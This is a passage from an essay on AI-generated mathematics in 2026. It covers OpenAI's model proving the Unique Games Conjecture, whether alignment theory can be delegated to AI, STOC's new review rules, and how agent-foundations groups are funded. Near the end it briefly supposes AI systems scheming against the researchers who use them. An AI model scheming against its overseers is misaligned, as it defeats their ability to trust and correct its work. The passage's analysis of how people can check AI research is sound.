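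The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 372 results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% settle the whole problem and another 27% settle special cases. A computer has checked 42% from start to finish in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. OpenAI said that a single AI agent produced almost every result from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

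These results also bear on Teixeira's objection about computing power. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so if failures cost as much as successes, including them raises the cost per result to between about $1,000 and $11,000. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions in an earlier batch took about $2,000 of computing at its public prices, which an independent theorist with a grant could afford.

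The evidence on access is mixed. Both batches came from models that OpenAI had not yet released, as Ruthenis feared. But Astra was public within months, and academics were using it by October, as Wentworth expected. Resolution treats access as an obstacle and argues for a large organisation partly because companies may share their best models only with outsiders who have invested heavily in security. It also predicts that its plan would need far more computing power than these costs suggest, because AI would pursue many lines of research at once as well as answer separate questions.

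#### The Unique Games proof

One of the 372 results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A standard version concerns equations such as

*x* − *y* = 3,

where each variable is a whole number from 0 to *k* − 1 and the arithmetic wraps around like a clock. If every equation in a system can hold at once, solving it is easy. A computer guesses a value for one variable, and the equations then fix every variable connected to it, so at most *k* guesses are enough for each connected group.

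The method fails if even 1% of the equations have to be false, because a false equation early in the chain invalidates everything after it. Khot conjectured that for any small ε, there is a *k* for which it is NP-hard to tell a system in which a fraction 1 − ε of the equations can hold from one in which at most a fraction ε can. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem. Theorists had already shown that if the conjecture were true, a standard method of finding approximate solutions would be the best that any efficient algorithm could offer for many optimisation problems.

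OpenAI's model proved the conjecture, and the proof has a Lean certificate. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and has worked towards a proof for many years, describes the main construction as a completely new and bizarre code built by some recursive method. People had stated the conjecture exactly, spent two decades working on its consequences, and produced the earlier results the proof draws on. OpenAI's staff chose the problem and asked for a solution, but the new ideas in the proof appear to be the model's.

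This fits part of Nesov's argument. Khot's work was useful to the AI that proved the conjecture, and he did not need to know how to prove it himself. Two other results from the same release suggest that people's methods, as well as their questions, can be useful to an AI. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises a favourite technique in the solutions to two entirely different problems. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended it. But these were complete, published pieces of mathematics, so they are weak evidence that an AI could make as much use of a half-finished agenda.

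### When nobody has stated the question

An AI could start on Khot's conjecture without further explanation, but even ordinary mathematical problems are not always so clear. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems, many of which AI has since attempted. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated a problem ambiguously, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version.

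The difficulty is much greater in agent foundations. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum thread, turned to whether mathematicians worried about their jobs could work on alignment. One commenter thought many problems in agent foundations were either badly defined or too hard to make progress on, and gave the example of counterlogicals, which concern what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true. An agent needs something like them to consider what would happen if it took $10 when its own program guarantees that it will take $5.

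Suppose a researcher asks an AI for a rule that lists the consequences of a premise that the axioms of arithmetic disprove. If the list has to include the premise, the axioms and everything that follows from the two together, it must include every statement, even 0 = 1. If the researcher leaves out the axioms, the rule can return the premise and almost nothing else. An AI could easily prove both facts, but neither would help the agent choose. Until somebody writes better requirements for the rule, there is no theorem for the AI to prove.

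MIRI turned to mathematics in 2013 for its precision, and that same precision now makes a problem suitable for AI. In the 2026 thread, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen doubted that anyone could direct mathematicians to the parts of alignment that matter. If he is right, it will also be hard to direct AI systems to them.

AFFINE's organisers hold a similar view. They expect AI to keep improving fastest at research within an established framework, where developers can easily reward good answers. They also think it is very hard to evaluate intellectual work that you could not do yourself. So they expect progress to depend on people who understand the problem well enough to find the right questions, and designed their seminar to train them. AFFINE raises money for this training and so has an interest in the conclusion, but Resolution, whose strategy depends on automation, largely agrees. Its founders wrote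 in June 2026 that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models did not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers.

People who use the models report more encouraging experiences. Abram Demski found that Claude Opus 4.8 had passed a kind of tipping point, after which he could keep making progress in a way he could not before. AFFINE's organisers thought Anthropic's next model, Fable, was much better again at technical mathematics. But Demski has worked on these questions for many years, so his experience shows what AI can add to a theorist's own understanding, not that AI could work from his notes alone.

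AI systems can also write many questions. While a mathematician was preparing a survey called *Math for AI Safety*, Claude and GPT produced more than 100 pages of open problems across eight research agendas. The mathematician published the problems for others to work on, but a list like this doesn't show how many of them matter to safety.

The famous AI results of 2026 are in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and none establishes that an AI system is safe. Even Resolution, which argued for automating safety theory, cited AI's disproof of a geometry conjecture of Erdős but named no safety theorem that an AI had proved. Handing research to AI seems most likely to succeed soon where researchers have already reduced part of the safety problem to ordinary mathematics. ARC's work on predicting networks, for example, has produced conjectures in complexity theory that an outsider could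 settle without a view about alignment.

Supplying such problems may become valuable in itself. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Terence Tao worries that AI is using up mathematics' stock of good open problems, and that even a rumour that someone is working on one can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. That is bad for a mathematician who hoped to develop a subject slowly, but a safety theorist with a well-stated problem might welcome the effort.

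### Judging theory that its authors may not understand

Irving thinks theory may be unusually easy to automate because models can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and check proofs, according to Reed, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. Resolution hopes that proofs and experiments together will screen out more false progress than either would alone. Agent foundations has less of this protection. Alex Altair of Dovetail has written that it is hard even to think how experiments would be relevant to his work.

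Theoretical computer scientists already have to deal with a large volume of AI-assisted theory. STOC, one of their main conferences, usually received about 800 papers a year, but it lists 1,665 for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. People who solve problems this way would probably be unable to answer questions about their results or suggest what to do next.

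The organisers therefore adopted new rules as an experiment. Each person may be an author of at most five submissions, and every paper is public and carries its authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but an author must appear in a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the result, its importance and the main ideas of the proof. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, which would take 555 hours for 1,665 papers at 20 minutes each.

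By this standard, the Unique Games paper might have failed when it first appeared. The day after its release, Aaronson wrote that apparently no human had yet understood it. Moshkovitz found it impossible to read without AI help and had to ask Astra to assemble some of its central claims from different parts of the text. A conference can reject such a paper and wait for someone to explain it, but safety researchers who expect superhuman AI within a year or two may not have time to wait.

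They would also lose more by skipping the explanation. The Lean certificate is enough for anyone who only wants to know whether Khot's conjecture is true, but people using a safety theorem also need to know whether its assumptions hold for the system they are about to build. A proof checker could have caught the mistake in the first version of the debate theorem, but it would have accepted the assumption that the human judge's final answers are correct, because that assumption is part of the theorem's statement. Aaronson expects mathematicians who understood all 372 results to find practical applications for some of them. He regards this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave the applications to AI as well.

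Resolution's founders say they are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are not scheming against them. Models make mistakes, which are hardest to catch where the work relies on research judgement. Christiano has similar doubts about leaving the research to stronger AI.

### Did the argument come before the money?

For agent foundations, the handoff argument came long after the research and reverses part of its original rationale. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein chose problems partly because people could not safely delegate them to AI. A decade later, defenders of the same kind of work recommended it as preparation for delegating to AI. This is the best evidence for Segerie's suspicion. The change could still be honest, since few people in 2014 expected AI to become so good at mathematics while people could still supervise it. An adviser to MIRI's theorists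 had raised the possibility of AI assistance in 2024, before Nesov's post, and MIRI closed the team anyway.

Jurkovic's advice helps distinguish a real change of plan from a new justification for old habits. Theorists who took a handoff seriously would make their work easier for outsiders to follow, learn to supervise AI researchers and put off heavy engineering. Resolution has reorganised around automation, and Demski uses AI models in his research. AFFINE's seminar is a less clear case, because its organisers want people who can judge AI research but discouraged participants from trying to produce results that outsiders could easily recognise.

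Among funders, ARIA has the clearest record of making this argument first. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis already relied on it, and ARIA later moved money to tools because of the same expectation. But ARIA made the argument about formal verification, where a computer can check the output.

Resolution also made its case before it got its largest grant, launching in June 2026 with a plan to automate theory and a goal of raising $100–150 million. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The total is about eleven times what it gave MIRI from 2016 to 2020, though Resolution will spend some of it on experiments and a small programme of grants to others.

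The terms suit a plan to hand the research to AI better than a hedge against late AI, because a funder hedging against a long timeline would have little reason to hurry or to pay for so much computing power now. However, Resolution wrote the announcement and gives its own reasons for the work. Coefficient Giving may have accepted those reasons, or it may have been backing Irving and his colleagues for their record. Its grants to Timaeus, whose researchers helped found Resolution, came three months before Nesov's post, and the two sentences it published about those grants do not mention AI finishing the work.

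The smaller agent foundations groups need the argument most, but their funders have rarely made it in public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not explain individual grants. Ryan Kidd explained his donation to PIBBSS, but one of his reasons, which concerned the failure of plans to have AI help with alignment, was almost the opposite of Nesov's.
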